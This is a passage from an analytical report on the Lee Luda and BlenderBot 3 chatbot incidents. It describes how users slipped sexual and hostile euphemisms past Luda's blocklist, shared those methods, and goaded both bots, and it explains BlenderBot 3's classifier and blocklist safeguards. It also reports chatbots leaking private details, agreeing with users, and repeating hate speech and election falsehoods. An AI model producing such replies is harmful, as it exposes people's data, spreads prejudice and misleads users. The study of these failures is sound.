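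Euphemisms probably worked so well because they contained nothing for the blocklist to catch, but the model could still match them with suitable replies. It had trained on billions of messages, many of them between couples, who hint at sex far more often than they name it. Training on more private messages would make this problem worse, because the model would get better at responding to hints while the blocklist stayed the same.

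Users elicited these responses from Lee Luda and coordinated by sharing their methods. A method that worked for one person worked for the next because the database still contained the same sentences and the blocklist still lacked the same words.

### The study of 639 screenshots

*Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined how people treated Luda while it was online. The researchers collected posts from a forum devoted to Luda on DC Inside, a Korean site similar to Reddit. The posts date from 1 to 8 January 2021, after the forum opened and before a large number of trolls arrived. After removing duplicates and suspected fakes, the researchers had 639 posts, each with a single screenshot showing both sides of the conversation.

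Three of them then labelled each post twice. The first label described the conversation, based mainly on what the user had typed. The second described what the user was trying to do, and for that they also considered the title the user had given the post. They agreed moderately well, scoring 0.65 on the first label and 0.60 on the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

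Users appeared to want friendly or romantic conversation in 42 per cent of the posts. Another 23 per cent involved hate speech, controversial social issues, sexual perversion or harassment.

| What the user was apparently doing | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Talking without testing Luda | 314 | 49.1% |
| Testing its technical abilities, for instance with typos or repeated sentences | 114 | 17.8% |
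| Testing its views on social issues | 72 | 11.3% |
| Steering it towards romance, submission or sex | 64 | 10.0% |
| Testing its response to hate speech or harassment | 54 | 8.5% |
| Trying to get private information out of it | 21 | 3.3% |

These figures are shares of the conversations people chose to post on one forum, and people post conversations they find funny, touching or shocking. They don't measure how often ordinary users abused Luda in private. The sample also ends just before the trolls arrived, so it probably understates the later abuse.

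The individual conversations show more about how users gamed Luda. In one, a user told Luda to stop being a feminist, and it replied that it had been just about to stop. When the user called feminists pigs, Luda said it had got the message and that the user's words were somewhat scary. The user posted this under a title announcing that they had told Luda to stop being a feminist, as if they had changed its mind. But Luda's replies contain no opinion about feminism. "I was just about to stop" could answer a request to stop doing almost anything. The user supplied the political content, and Luda seemed to agree because it replied with a compliant sentence from its database.

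In other posts, users who weren't trying to test Luda said they were astonished when it brought up a controversial subject first. Some people who raised an everyday topic, such as the address for a chicken delivery, got back what looked like somebody's private information. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model might have reconstructed it. But if the commission described Luda correctly, a simpler explanation is that a woman had once sent her address to a friend and Scatter Lab had failed to remove the sentence.

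*Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper by the same researchers, compares how users behaved towards Luda with how they presented the conversation to the forum. The researchers labelled 104 of the 639 posts, or 16 per cent, "double-faced", meaning that the user was pleasant to Luda in the chat and then mocked it in the post's title. They found this label the hardest to agree on, so the exact share is doubtful.

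Double-faced users would be a problem for any company that trained a chatbot on its conversations with users. A filter could remove messages from a user who swore at Luda, but if a user flattered it for an hour to get a humiliating reply, the conversation would look friendly. The title that revealed the user's intent was on another website.

### The claim that users taught Luda to hate

The Diplomat made the claim most fully, writing that a "personalization element" allowed users to train Luda and that they were training it to produce hate speech against women, sexual minorities, foreigners and disabled people. The Korea Herald wrote in a subheading that users had "taught" Luda hate speech, although the article reported Kim's denial. The AI Incident Database's *Korean Chatbot Luda Made Offensive Remarks towards Minority Groups* quotes that subheading in its classification of the case. The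 academic paper *Unethical Expressions in Messenger Talks for Interactive Artificial Intelligence* (Go, Nam and Song, 2022) begins by stating, without giving evidence, that Tay and Luda both had to shut down because they had learned everything users typed, including the unethical parts.

Scatter Lab said the remarks came from the original training data, not from conversations during the service. According to Moon, the company's position was that Luda only passed on what it had heard.

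Kim had already addressed the question in his answers of 8 January. In Choi's report he said that Luda would "not immediately apply conversations with users to its learning". He planned to use them later, after labelers, who mark examples for a model to train on, had indicated which kinds of talk were acceptable. The Korea Herald adds that Scatter Lab wanted to train Luda on the hostile attacks themselves and to apply the first results within the first quarter of 2021.

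This was a plan to retrain Luda in batches, using the abuse to help it recognise abuse. If Kim was telling the truth, users' words had not entered Luda's training by 8 January, three days before the company suspended it. Kim thought that Tay, by contrast, had learned directly from users, though he admitted he did not know exactly how Microsoft had trained it.

The commission's findings support Kim's account, though as chief executive he had an obvious reason on 8 January to reassure people that Luda was not another Tay. In Park's summary of the findings, the replies came from a database of women's KakaoTalk messages, with no mention of anything Luda's users had typed. Scatter Lab also gained little by blaming its original data, and blaming the trolls would have been more comfortable. Blaming the data meant admitting that it had released a chatbot with hateful material already in it, and it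 drew attention to the private messages just as people were getting angry about them.

The screenshots alone can't show whether Luda was corrupted by its users or by its training data. Neither Scatter Lab nor Microsoft, in Tay's case, appears to have published a comparison of its chatbot's replies before and after the abuse.

The "personalization element" may still have been real, though The Diplomat did not explain which feature it meant. Cho and colleagues reproduce a screenshot that a user shared with the forum as a tip. The user threatened to leave unless Luda raised its "intimacy level", and a system message announced that the level had gone up by one. If this score affected how Luda talked, users could make it more affectionate towards themselves, and they might naturally call that training. But a score for one user's conversation would not make Luda insult lesbians when talking to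 someone else.

Ordinary private messages contain enough prejudice to account for Luda's remarks. The best evidence comes from Go and colleagues, although they had blamed the users. They searched about 1.4 million words of Korean messenger conversations that the National Institute of Korean Language had compiled in 2019, and found 2,769 swear words and 172 hateful or discriminatory expressions, most often about nationality, race or gender. The discriminatory remarks came from friends of similar age and background complaining about people who weren't there, and none was aimed at the other person in the chat.

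That is about one discriminatory expression per 8,000 words. At that rate, Luda's database would have contained about 60,000 before any filtering, if its sentences averaged five words each. This estimate is very rough, because the two collections came from different people and Go and colleagues give no separate figure for remarks about sexuality, the subject that caused Luda the most trouble. But it makes the company's explanation easy to believe even if trolls contributed nothing.

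Go and colleagues also show why a blocklist would have missed much of this. Most of the swearing was single words, but the discriminatory expressions averaged nearly eight words and often ran over several messages. In one example, someone tells a friend never to go to China, the friend asks why, and the first person says it is dirty. No word in the exchange is offensive. If Luda had stored "it's really dirty" as a separate sentence, it could have used that sentence to answer a question about any country or group of people.

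The original data, together with a program that could attach an ambiguous sentence to the wrong subject, therefore explains most of Luda's discriminatory replies. Users who asked loaded questions helped to produce the offensive meaning but did not change the model. The data also explains the names, addresses and bank details that users reported. It explains why Luda had replies that suited sexual conversations, but Luda gave so many of them because users shared ways around the blocklist.

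### The argument about blame

Korean commentators argued about whether the company or its users were responsible. Lee thought the bigger problem was the company, which had provided a service "below the level of social consensus". Choi reported that Lee accepted that an AI would be imperfect and would reflect its society, but did not think this excused the company. He thought Scatter Lab should have corrected or supplemented any biased training data before launch. He wanted the company to suspend Luda, submit it to a public audit for discrimination and hatred, and reopen it afterward.

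Kim's defence was that people would always behave unacceptably towards an AI and that developers could not anticipate everything they would say. This has some merit, because users worked at getting past the blocklist, and a small company's internal testing cannot reproduce everything that several hundred thousand strangers will try. He also said that the gender of the user or the chatbot made little difference to this behaviour, and that the female version had simply been ready first. The Diplomat reported that many Koreans saw it differently, and linked men swapping ways to make a young woman's character sexually submissive to the country's recent scandals over sexual violence, including a ring that had exploited women online.

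Namgung Hoon, the chief executive of Kakao Games, also defended Luda, saying that it was not guilty of anything by embodying the prejudices of young people. He worried that the government would respond with regulations that stifled a new industry. But Lee had accused the company that chose the chatbot's sentences, and Namgung did not answer that accusation by pointing out that the prejudices came from real people.

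Kim's argument also counts against the company. He had said that the abuse was "fully expected" and that keywords could not stop it, yet keywords were the main protection Luda had at launch. The users who harassed Luda are responsible for what they typed and for encouraging others, but not for what Luda told people who had asked it an innocent question. *The Impact of Ethical Issues on Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Kim, 2021) treats the sexual harassment of Luda separately from Luda's hate speech, and identifies the hate speech as the main reason for the suspension.

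Lee's demand that the company filter out hatred in advance was harder to meet than he suggested. The quickest way would have been to put "lesbian" on the blocklist, but then Luda would have shut down conversations with lesbians who mentioned their own lives, as Zo had done with Muslims. Scatter Lab could instead have deleted the hateful sentences from the 100 million before launch, since a retrieval chatbot can only send sentences that are in its database. But "I really hate that" is a fine answer to a question about coriander. To stop Luda from sending it after a question about lesbians, Scatter Lab would have had to judge the question and the reply together.

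## What did Scatter Lab change before Luda returned?

Scatter Lab relaunched Lee Luda on 27 October 2022, 21 months after suspending it. The company said it had erased the first chatbot's database and model. The new Luda generated its replies instead of picking them from women's private messages, and Scatter Lab had added a system for detecting and penalising abusive users. After the suspension but before the relaunch, a regulator fined the company for misusing the private messages, and some of the people who had supplied them went to court.

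### Discarding the first Luda

On 15 January 2021, within a week of the suspension, Scatter Lab announced that it would discard Luda's entire database and the conversation model. Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, reported that the company would do so as soon as two official investigations had finished. Scatter Lab promised to delete the messages people had given to its older apps, Science of Love and Text At, only for users who asked. By August it said that it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected to develop Luda, according to Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, an interview with Kim Jong-yoon, the chief executive.

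Scatter Lab told Koo's newspaper that it was discarding the database and the model because users were worried. It said there was no risk of a leak, because the database held only separate, de-identified sentences and the model stored patterns as numbers.

Starting again was sure to remove the hateful sentences, along with anything users might have taught the model. But it also destroyed the best evidence of whether they had taught it anything. If the company erased everything, nobody can now ask the old model neutral questions, or look up what a woman was complaining about when she wrote the words that Luda used about lesbians.

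### The privacy ruling

On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had broken the country's privacy law in eight ways, none of which concerned Luda's hateful replies. It ordered the company to correct its practices and pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. This was the commission's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information.

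The main issue was consent. The terms people accepted when they logged in to Science of Love or Text At listed "new service development" as one use of their data, and Scatter Lab relied on that phrase. The commission held that users could not have foreseen from those words that the company would build a chatbot from their private messages. Logging in therefore did not count as consent, and the company had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that Yoon Jong-in, who chaired the commission, said companies may not take information from one service and use it indiscriminately in another, and must clearly inform people and get their consent.

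The commission also found that the messages were not anonymous and that Scatter Lab had trained the model without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The law firm Shin & Kim noted a related violation in its commentary on the decision, *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021): Scatter Lab had shared messages from the response database without pseudonymising them, that is, without replacing names and other details that point to a particular person.

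Several other violations concerned the older apps. Scatter Lab had collected information about children under 14 without their guardians' consent, and the Future of Privacy Forum puts the number of children at more than 200,000. It had also processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent, and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. From October 2019 to January 2021, it had published AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, together with 1,431 sentences from messages, which included 22 first names and 34 locations.

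Yoon said that even the experts had disagreed and that the commission had never had a more intense debate. The commission's reasoning matters more than the money, which came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages Scatter Lab had used. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a company that wants to train its next chatbot on what people typed to the last one, because those people would also need a clear explanation of what they were agreeing to.

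### The users' lawsuit

Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that 286 of the people whose messages Scatter Lab had used had applied to join a group lawsuit by the evening of 21 January 2021, without waiting for the commission.

On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs in a class action against Scatter Lab. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court agreed with the commission that the company had not obtained meaningful consent. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training a chatbot was "scientific research", which would have exempted it from asking for consent.

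Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per affected user and that Scatter Lab appealed. Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as under appeal. The company has good reason to fight it. Paying 300 plaintiffs the highest award would total 120 million won, slightly more than the commission's fine, but if all 600,000 people claimed the lowest award and won, Scatter Lab would owe 60 billion won.

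### Replies that nobody had written

Scatter Lab planned to train the new Luda on private messages, as it had the old one, but with clearer permission. Kim told Chea that the company had rewritten the terms of Science of Love and was asking users again for permission to use their conversations. He said that the company de-identified the messages more strictly than the government suggested and that outside experts regularly evaluated the process.

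Scatter Lab changed how Luda used its database. Kim said the company was training the chatbot to say only sentences that were not in the database. For example, if the database contained "I'm still doing this", Luda would say "I'm working hard". He described this as getting a hint from the database. By the relaunch, Scatter Lab had a generative model called Luda Gen 1, which wrote replies on the spot from the context of the conversation. Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that this fundamentally blocked Luda from sending sentences written by humans, and that the company had also pseudonymised its training data.

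The first of these claims can't be literally true, because any chatbot that says "good night" is repeating something people have written, but it is more reasonable for long or unusual sentences. The old Luda could send a stored address to a stranger word for word, while a generative model has no list of sentences to copy from. It can still reproduce a passage from its training data, especially one that appeared many times, so pseudonymising also matters. If the company replaces an address before training, the model can't learn the real one.

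Kim maintained that the old Luda had leaked very little. He said that Scatter Lab had removed "all the letters and numbers" from the database so that Luda could not reveal passwords, phone numbers or bank accounts. He must have meant letters of the Latin alphabet, since removing Korean letters too would have left no text. That would remove most passwords, but not names or streets written in Korean. He also said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots had been manipulated or pixelated, but he had no explanation for the twentieth. Fakes probably did circulate, since Cho and colleagues had to weed out suspected ones, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked Kim's count.

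Kim accepted that the legal and technical arguments were not enough. He said people might still feel that the sentences were theirs, however strictly the company filtered the messages. The company meant to address that feeling, as well as the leaks, by not repeating the sentences.

### Keeping hatred out of the training data

Composing replies does much less to prevent hateful ones. A model trained on insults about foreigners can write new ones, and the company then has no stored sentence to find and delete. The change may have helped with one of the first Luda's faults, which was applying a remark about one thing to another. A model that writes its reply to fit the question is less likely to answer a question about lesbians with someone's opinion of a restaurant, but it is also better at writing an insult that fits the question.

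Scatter Lab addressed prejudice mainly by labeling the data more thoroughly. Staff wrote a guideline based on government guidance and research on AI ethics, and three people then judged whether each item was discriminatory. Kim admitted that even scholars found this difficult. He gave the example "I don't like that person", which is harmless in most conversations but discriminatory in some.

Using three judges protects well against carelessness. Suppose each judge wrongly passes one hateful sentence in ten, and the company follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will pass fewer than three in a hundred. But their mistakes on a sentence like Kim's are not independent, because all three lack the same information. If they see the sentence without the conversation around it, they will all pass it, and adding more judges won't help.

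Scatter Lab also gave the relaunched Luda what it called "Relationship Point Fine-tuning", extra training on the principles of conversations that build close relationships. This may have made Luda kinder, but it was not obviously a safety measure. Closeness can work against safety, because a chatbot trained to be a good friend may agree with users unless it also learns when a friend would object. The first Luda had agreed with a user who told it to stop being a feminist.

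### Dealing with persistent users

Kim explained to Chea why the first blocklist had failed. Before the 2020 launch, about 2,000 people tested Luda for some six months, and the company banned the biased and violent words it found in their conversations. After the launch, by his count, 820,000 people talked to Luda, more than newspapers had reported.

A list made this way can miss phrases that users will find, because there are so many more users than testers. If one person in 10,000 would think of trying a particular hostile euphemism, the chance that none of 2,000 testers tries it is about 82 per cent, so it will probably never get onto the list. Among 820,000 users, about 82 will try it, and any one of them could post it on a forum for the rest. Even with ten times as many testers, Scatter Lab could still have missed rarer tricks.

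For the relaunch, Scatter Lab therefore added a model that detected abuse by users and a system for penalizing it. The company also planned to keep monitoring problem keywords and to strengthen the penalties later. These measures followed a chatbot ethics checklist that Scatter Lab had announced with South Korea's science ministry and two public bodies. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025) treats the checklist as the company's response to the Luda controversy.

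Unlike a blocklist, a detection model can, at least in principle, learn from examples to recognize harassing messages that contain no forbidden words. People had used such messages to get round the first Luda's filter. In January 2021, a troll could try 50 phrasings in an evening and lose nothing when 49 of them failed. Penalties make this riskier if failed attempts count against the account, and Scatter Lab should find it easier to restrict accounts when the chatbot runs on the company's own app.

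Neither measure would do much about users who flattered Luda to mock it elsewhere. A false alarm also does more harm than Zo's needless refusals did, because a detector that mistook a bullied Muslim girl for a troll could get her punished. Lee doesn't describe the penalties or how often the detector flagged innocent people, so it is hard to judge whether Scatter Lab balanced catching trolls against protecting innocent users well.

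### Scatter Lab's test

Lee's article gives only the company's own measurements of the new Luda. From 4 to 23 October 2022, Scatter Lab ran a split test, giving some users the new version and others the previous model. Users of the new version talked to it about 40 per cent more each week, and the share who had more than 300 conversations on the first day was 67 per cent higher. The company said it had erased the original Luda, so the previous model was presumably an interim version, and the test does not compare the relaunched Luda with the one that caused the scandal.

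Scatter Lab sampled Luda's replies at random and found 99.56 per cent of them safe, against a target of 99 per cent. Lee does not give the size of the sample. One unsafe reply among 225 would produce that figure, and so would 44 among 10,000, but only the larger sample would be good evidence that Luda had met the target. He also does not report who judged the replies or what they counted as unsafe.

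Even if the figure is accurate, someone who received 300 replies in a day would get at least one unsafe reply on average. One newspaper counted 70 million chats for the first Luda. At the same rate, that many replies would include about 308,000 unsafe ones.

A random sample also mostly measures how Luda treats people who are not attacking it. If 2 per cent of messages were attempts to provoke Luda, and it gave unsafe replies to a fifth of them but to no other messages, it would score 99.6 per cent. Yet a determined user could get an unsafe reply within a few tries. A better test would have had people attack the chatbot and counted their successes separately.

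Users also took about 85 per cent more screenshots per person. Scatter Lab reported this as a sign that people enjoyed the new Luda, and they may well have been saving funny or affectionate replies. But users had also shared screenshots when they got the first Luda to say something vile, so the increase could also have come from trolling.

### Learning from the abuse

In January 2021 Kim planned to train Luda on the attacks against it once staff had labelled them. The company discarded that model within months, but Kim still thought abuse could be useful. In August he told Chea that there were many ways to tempt an AI into discriminatory remarks, and that he expected this to be a great opportunity to improve Luda's ability to handle them.

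He did not explain whether this meant training on the abusive conversations or having engineers study them. The training data he did describe came from Science of Love, where people were talking to each other. If Scatter Lab did use the attacks, its January 2021 plan was the safer way to do it, because staff would decide what Luda should learn from them. Trolls could then influence which situations the chatbot practised, but they could not mark their own insults as good replies.

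## What happened when Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public?

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on Friday 5 August 2022. By Monday, journalists had published screenshots in which it claimed that Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. Some journalists compared it with Tay. But if Meta's earlier written explanation of how the chatbot would learn is right, nothing users typed that weekend could have changed the model. Meta kept the demo running and later published figures on how often the chatbot and its users sent inappropriate messages.

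### A demo for collecting conversations

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Meta's researchers built it by training an existing language model, OPT-175B, on conversations and related tasks. It wrote its own replies, could search the internet, and kept a long-term memory of its conversation with each user. If someone wrote "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", the chatbot might store the note "I have a black cat" and mention the cat later.

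The researchers wanted organic data, meaning conversations and feedback from the public. Paid annotators are expensive and talk about assigned topics, so a model trained only on their conversations may be unprepared for what the public wants to discuss. Meta planned to train later versions on the new conversations and to release the conversations to other researchers with identifying details removed.

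Unlike Scatter Lab, Meta told people at the start that it might release their conversations for research, and let them untick a box to exclude a conversation. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the post announcing the launch, users also had to accept that the chatbot could say untrue or offensive things, and promise not to provoke it into offensive statements on purpose. This promise was unlikely to stop people who already intended to provoke it.

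### Learning in batches

The title of the technical paper describes BlenderBot 3 as "continually" learning, but Shuster and colleagues explain in a footnote that training would take place in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". They add that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new conversations before studying how those conversations had affected its safety, since users might try to teach it misinformation or abuse.

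Microsoft published no such statement about Tay, so people can still disagree about whether Twitter users changed it within an afternoon. BlenderBot 3's timetable mostly settles that question. A troll who spent Saturday insisting that the 2020 election was stolen could influence his own conversation and the chatbot's notes about it, but a stranger who arrived on Sunday talked to a model with the same settings as on Friday.

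The chatbot's web search still allowed the public to affect what it told strangers. If someone published a false article and the search engine returned it, BlenderBot 3 could repeat the article's claims to anyone who asked about the subject. This would not change the model either.

Meta's publicity made the footnote easy to miss. The launch post claimed that "as more people interact with the model, the more it learns from its experiences", which sounds like the bot learns immediately. Bloomberg's *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) described chatbots in general as software that learns from interactions with the public, and then brought up Tay. Popular Science's headline, *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation*, suggested that BlenderBot 3 had already learned prejudice from its users. The bot could echo a user within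 one conversation, but it could not yet have learned one user's prejudice and repeated it to another.

### How the safeguards handled a message

Before BlenderBot 3 answered a question, such as what it thought of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a safety classifier and a blocklist screened the message. The classifier was a separate model that labeled messages as acceptable or unacceptable. If either check flagged the message, the chatbot changed the subject. It gave prepared answers to messages about self-harm or medical matters such as covid.

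If the question passed, the model decided whether to search the internet and whether to consult its memory. To search, it wrote a query, sent it to the search engine Mojeek, and copied out a relevant passage from the results. It then wrote a reply based on that passage and the conversation so far.

The classifier and the blocklist then checked the reply, and the chatbot again changed the subject if either flagged it. Otherwise the reply appeared with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user who clicked thumbs-down could choose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate" or "Nonsensical / Incorrect". The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could also click on a reply to see what the chatbot had searched for and which passage it had used.

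This was a better defence than the one Zo appeared to have, because it covered the chatbot's replies as well as users' messages. The classifier also took the conversation into account, so it had a chance of catching ambiguous replies like Luda's.

But the classifier checked whether messages were safe, and a false message can be polite. Meta's researchers had trained it on toxic comments from Wikipedia and on messages from people who were trying to defeat such systems. A calm statement that Trump won in 2020 doesn't resemble those examples. The system had no separate check on whether a reply was true.

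The researchers also knew that the model needed its filters. They tested it without them, using three automatic tools to flag unsafe replies. At least one tool flagged 1.1 per cent of its replies to safe messages, but 27.8 per cent of its replies to unsafe messages designed to provoke it. The original BlenderBot did better on that hardest set, with 16.1 per cent of its replies flagged. Shuster and colleagues also published two conversations, about virtual reality and kidney transplants, in which a bad reply had got past the filters.

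### The first weekend

Some of BlenderBot 3's worst answers were to ordinary questions. In an exchange that the blogger John Gruber (2022) quoted from the news site Insider, a reporter asked who the current president was. The chatbot named Trump, adding that he had been "indirectly elected to a four-year term via the electoral college in 2016". When the reporter asked about Joe Biden, it replied that he had run in 2020 and lost. Gruber himself asked it who had won the 2020 election. It replied that Trump had, "but only because of voter fraud", then asked Gruber where he was when Trump was elected and answered its own question with "At my house eating pizza."

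Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz posted many of the early screenshots. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that they showed BlenderBot 3 claiming that Trump was still president and calling Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, the world's greatest president. In another screenshot, the chatbot said that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". JNS's *Anti-Semitic robots*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the chatbot had used this to argue that Jewish control of the economy was "not implausible". When the Popular Science reporter objected to an antisemitic conspiracy theory it had just repeated, it asked about Ashkenazi Jews being more intelligent than average.

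Other replies were merely strange. Meyer (2022) noted in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that the chatbot claimed to be a Christian and a plumber. It also told one person that Zuckerberg was "great and a very smart man" and another that he was "too creepy and manipulative". Mobile Marketing Magazine's *BlenderBot3 on Zuckerberg* (2022) relayed a BBC test in which the chatbot said his company "exploits people for money".

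BlenderBot 3's opinions of Zuckerberg could change without the chatbot working them out on its own or "being taught" them, the two possibilities raised in HotHardware's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg Creepy, Manipulative And Unethical*. The large version chose its words partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question could get a different answer each time. Its answers also depended on the rest of the conversation and on its search results, and the internet contains plenty of praise and abuse of Zuckerberg.

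Outdated web pages probably explain some of the false answers too. The remark about the electoral college reads like a reference work written while Trump was in office, and the model copied passages from its search results. Shuster and colleagues had warned that copying from outdated pages could cause errors. In a tweet quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Horwitz said that when asked about Facebook, the chatbot kept mentioning Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy in the Facebook data scandal, and seemed to think that Zuckerberg "is testifying". Zuckerberg had testified about the scandal in 2018.

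The stereotypes could also have come from the web or from the text used to train OPT-175B, which included Reddit discussions, and a few screenshots aren't enough to tell which. In the published exchanges about the election, users got these replies just by asking, whereas Twitter users had tricked Tay into repeating sentences they dictated.

### Meta's answer

Unlike Microsoft with Tay, Meta left BlenderBot 3 online, which Gruber said boggled his mind. On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, added a note to the launch post. She called it "painful to see some of these offensive responses" but argued that researchers needed public demos to build robust chatbots. She wrote that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations and would use them to improve the system.

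Meyer thought this was reasonable, because offensive replies are better discovered in a research demo than in a finished product. Cooper, a campaigner who had lobbied Silicon Valley companies about antisemitism for decades, was less patient, and told JNS that the companies always said they were still looking at it.

Pineau's argument is strongest for problems a laboratory can't foresee, such as the thousands of ways strangers will try to provoke a chatbot. It is much weaker for mistakes about who is president, because any employee could have asked that question before the launch. The answers varied, so a tester would have had to ask more than once. If BlenderBot 3 got the president wrong one time in ten, someone who asked once would probably miss the mistake, but someone who asked 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

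The warnings also did not reach people who came across screenshots of offensive replies on Twitter. Unlike the demo's users, these people had not agreed to risk seeing such replies.

### What users flagged and what annotators found

Pineau reported that users had flagged 0.11 per cent of 260,000 replies as inappropriate, or about 286. The figure is based on feedback from a quarter of participants and counts only the replies they reported, so it may understate how many were inappropriate.

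*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) later analysed 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share between 5 August and 17 November 2022. Users had flagged about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's replies. The researchers then paid annotators to judge about 13,000 messages from users and the chatbot. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided. They found 1.1 per cent of the chatbot's replies inappropriate, about eleven times the proportion users had flagged.

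| Share of messages | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Chatbot replies that annotators judged inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Users' messages that annotators judged inappropriate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |

Most of the gap probably comes from people not using the feedback buttons. Only 31 per cent of users gave any feedback, and 81 per cent of conversations contained none. The 0.1 per cent figure counts unrated replies as acceptable because nobody flagged them.

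Some users also did not want to report offensive replies. Someone who has spent ten messages coaxing an insult out of a chatbot will be pleased to get it, and so may someone who shares the prejudice it expresses. Consistent with this, annotators found inappropriate replies four times as often in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, but users flagged them at almost exactly the same rate in both.

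Users also flagged acceptable replies. Annotators checked 2,272 replies flagged as inappropriate and rated 45.8 per cent of them good. The users may have been joking or disliked an opinion that the annotators found harmless. The annotators may also have made mistakes, and people often disagree about what is offensive.

Still, by a rough calculation, users flagged only about one in twenty of the replies that annotators would have called inappropriate. The chatbot sent about 2.76 million replies in these conversations, and annotators would have judged about 30,000 of them inappropriate if the same rate held throughout. Users flagged about 2,800, and annotators would have considered only about half of those bad.

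Neither rate properly covers the election claims. A user who knew that Biden had won would most likely have flagged them as "Nonsensical / Incorrect", and a user who believed the chatbot would have had no reason to flag them. Pineau reported that 1.36 per cent of replies were flagged as nonsensical, but that figure would include both false statements and gibberish.

### What counted as an adversarial conversation

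Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. By this rule, 60,128 of the 227,637 conversations, or about 26 per cent, were adversarial. The researchers had no direct way to know whether users intended to attack the chatbot.

In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, a single flagged message was enough to put the user in the adversarial group. Someone who described being harassed at work could therefore have ended up there if the classifier flagged a word they quoted. A patient troll who used polite language, like the people who flattered Luda and then mocked it on a forum, could have been placed in the standard group.

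The researchers called the split relatively arbitrary and also tried stricter limits. With a limit of 1 per cent, 47 per cent of conversations counted as adversarial. Annotators found 1.8 per cent of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in that group, compared with 0.3 per cent in the standard group. The size of the adversarial group depended heavily on the limit, but the chatbot behaved worse in that group at every limit they tried.

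Users behaved much worse than the chatbot. Annotators judged about one in ten of the users' messages inappropriate, and nearly one in four in adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues concluded that most of the chatbot's unsafe replies came when users goaded it or were abusive. This is plausible, although the comparison can't separate cause from effect in a single conversation. Meta planned to rely on methods for filtering out trolls to keep such users' messages out of the training data.

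### Publicity and the design of the page

Before the launch, Meta tested the chatbot with a small number of people recruited through advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that these people held far fewer adversarial conversations than the public did later, set off the safety classifier less often, and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. After the launch, many conversations centred on political controversies, Facebook and Zuckerberg.

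News coverage probably changed both who used BlenderBot 3 and what they asked it. Someone who has just read that the chatbot calls Zuckerberg creepy will want to see it happen, while people who click on an advertisement for it may want to talk about yoga. Pineau counted 70,000 conversations in about the first three days, and the later analysis included only about three times as many over 15 weeks, though it left out conversations that users had declined to share. Much of the traffic therefore seems to have arrived while the screenshots were spreading.

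A chatbot can look worse when its audience changes, even if the model stays the same. The annotators found that 0.59 per cent of replies were inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4 per cent in adversarial ones. At those rates, about 0.8 per cent of a chatbot's replies would be inappropriate if 10 per cent of them came from adversarial conversations, and about 1.3 per cent if 40 per cent did. A company that tests a chatbot without publicity can therefore underestimate how often it will give inappropriate replies after a well-publicised launch.

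Meta's launch post presented the live demo as its most stringent safety test, and reported that users had flagged 0.16 per cent of replies as rude or inappropriate. That figure came from 9,197 replies in the advertising test, so it represents about 15 flags. The rate was slightly lower after the launch, even though hostile users had arrived by then, which is another reason not to measure safety by flags.

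Xu and colleagues give no numbers to show that the advertising test was calmer than the public launch, and one figure in the earlier paper suggests otherwise. In that test, annotators judged 31 per cent of users' messages bad, and 42 per cent of those rude or inappropriate. That is 13 per cent of all users' messages, slightly more than the 10.3 per cent after the launch. The two samples may not be comparable, because users in the test talked to a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 and the paper doesn't report how many messages the annotators read. Publicity plausibly made users behave worse, but nobody outside Meta can work out by how much from these papers.

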